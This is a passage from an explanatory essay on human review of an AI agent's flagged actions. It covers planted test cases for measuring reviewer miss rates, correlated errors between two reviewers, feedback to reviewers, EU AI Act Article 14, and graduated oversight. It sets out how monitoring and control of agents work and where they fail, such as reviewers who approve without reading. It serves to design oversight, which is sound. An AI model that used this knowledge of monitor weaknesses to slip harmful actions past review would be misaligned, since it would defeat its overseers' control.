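To tell which option works, companies need to know how often their reviewers are wrong, and real harmful actions are too rare to measure this quickly. Planted cases, like those in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, help because the company knows the right answer in advance. A planted command must do nothing if a reviewer approves it, and reviewers should know that the company uses such tests.

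The tests need harmless cases as well as harmful ones, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by stopping every action. For the harmless cases, a company could use flagged actions that it has already run safely on a copy of its systems.

Planting too many harmful cases can change how reviewers treat real ones. If the company adds 20 to the 218 flags, the share of flags that are harmful rises from 8.3% to 16%, which gives a reviewer who can't tell planted cases from real ones good reason to stop more of both. Adding two raises the share only to about 9%, but collecting 50 results would then take 25 batches of 10,000 actions. If reviewers missed 8 of those 50, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 29%. Fifty results are therefore far too few to rank individual reviewers, though they are enough to judge the team's procedure.

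Planted cases can also show whether a second reviewer is worth the time. The company would send the same harmful cases to two people separately. If each person misses 30 of 180 cases, both should miss about 5 of the same cases if their errors are independent, and all 30 if they always make the same errors. A result near 30 would suggest choosing a second reviewer with different training or information, or not paying for one.

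### Showing reviewers how they did

The antibiotic research also tested feedback by showing some clinicians, for 18 months, how their prescribing compared with that of the best performers. In the year after the feedback stopped, their rate of inappropriate prescribing rose from 4.8% to 6.3%, a smaller rise than among those who had justified each order. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports that, of the three groups, only the feedback group was still doing significantly better than the control group. These clinicians may have learned what good prescribing looked like, while the others had mainly responded to a prompt.

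Feedback of this kind needs a standard for the right decision, such as the one prescribing guidelines provide. A company reviewing flags needs to plant test cases and rerun stopped commands in isolation, so that reviewers learn when they stopped a command needlessly as well as when they let harm through.

The company can fairly judge reviewers by their results over many cases if it can see both kinds of mistake. It usually can't judge a single real incident that way, so it does better to judge the reviewer's process, by checking whether they opened the log and looked for the fact that would settle the matter.

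### What the law and recent guidance ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act limits how far a company can forbid reviewers from dismissing flags, because people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to override it. From December 2027, the article will cover the uses listed in the act's Annex III, which include hiring, credit scoring and policing. A monitor that only checks a coding agent's commands would usually fall outside that list. For listed uses, a company could probably still allow only a senior person to override the system, but a block that nobody could lift would be hard to reconcile with the article.

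Article 14 also contains a two-person rule, but unlike the one described above, it applies to acting on a flag rather than dismissing one. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, the organisation may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. (Lawmakers can make exceptions for police and border authorities.) The second person protects against following a wrong flag, because the likely victim is someone the system has misidentified. A company should put its second reviewer wherever the more harmful mistake could occur, which won't always be at dismissal.

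Guidance for AI agents is moving towards graduated oversight, in which the amount of human review depends on the action. Researchers, AI companies and government institutes that met in Singapore in May 2026 recommended matching human intervention to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, since people can't approve every step an agent takes. They also favoured relaxing approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable. Singapore's own framework calls for human approval at checkpoints such as irreversible actions and unusual behaviour. OpenAI's browsing agent Operator asked the user to confirm some actions, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refused certain high-risk tasks.

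Graduated oversight is consistent with the arithmetic of the 218 flags, but an agent needs a long record to justify less review. If an agent completes 300 actions without harm, its true rate of harmful actions could still be as high as 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.2%, the base rate in the example, would take about 1,500 harmless actions in a row, all of the kind the company plans to stop reviewing. The company would also need to check those actions independently rather than rely on reviewers' approvals, because a reviewer who approves actions without reading them will make any agent look reliable.
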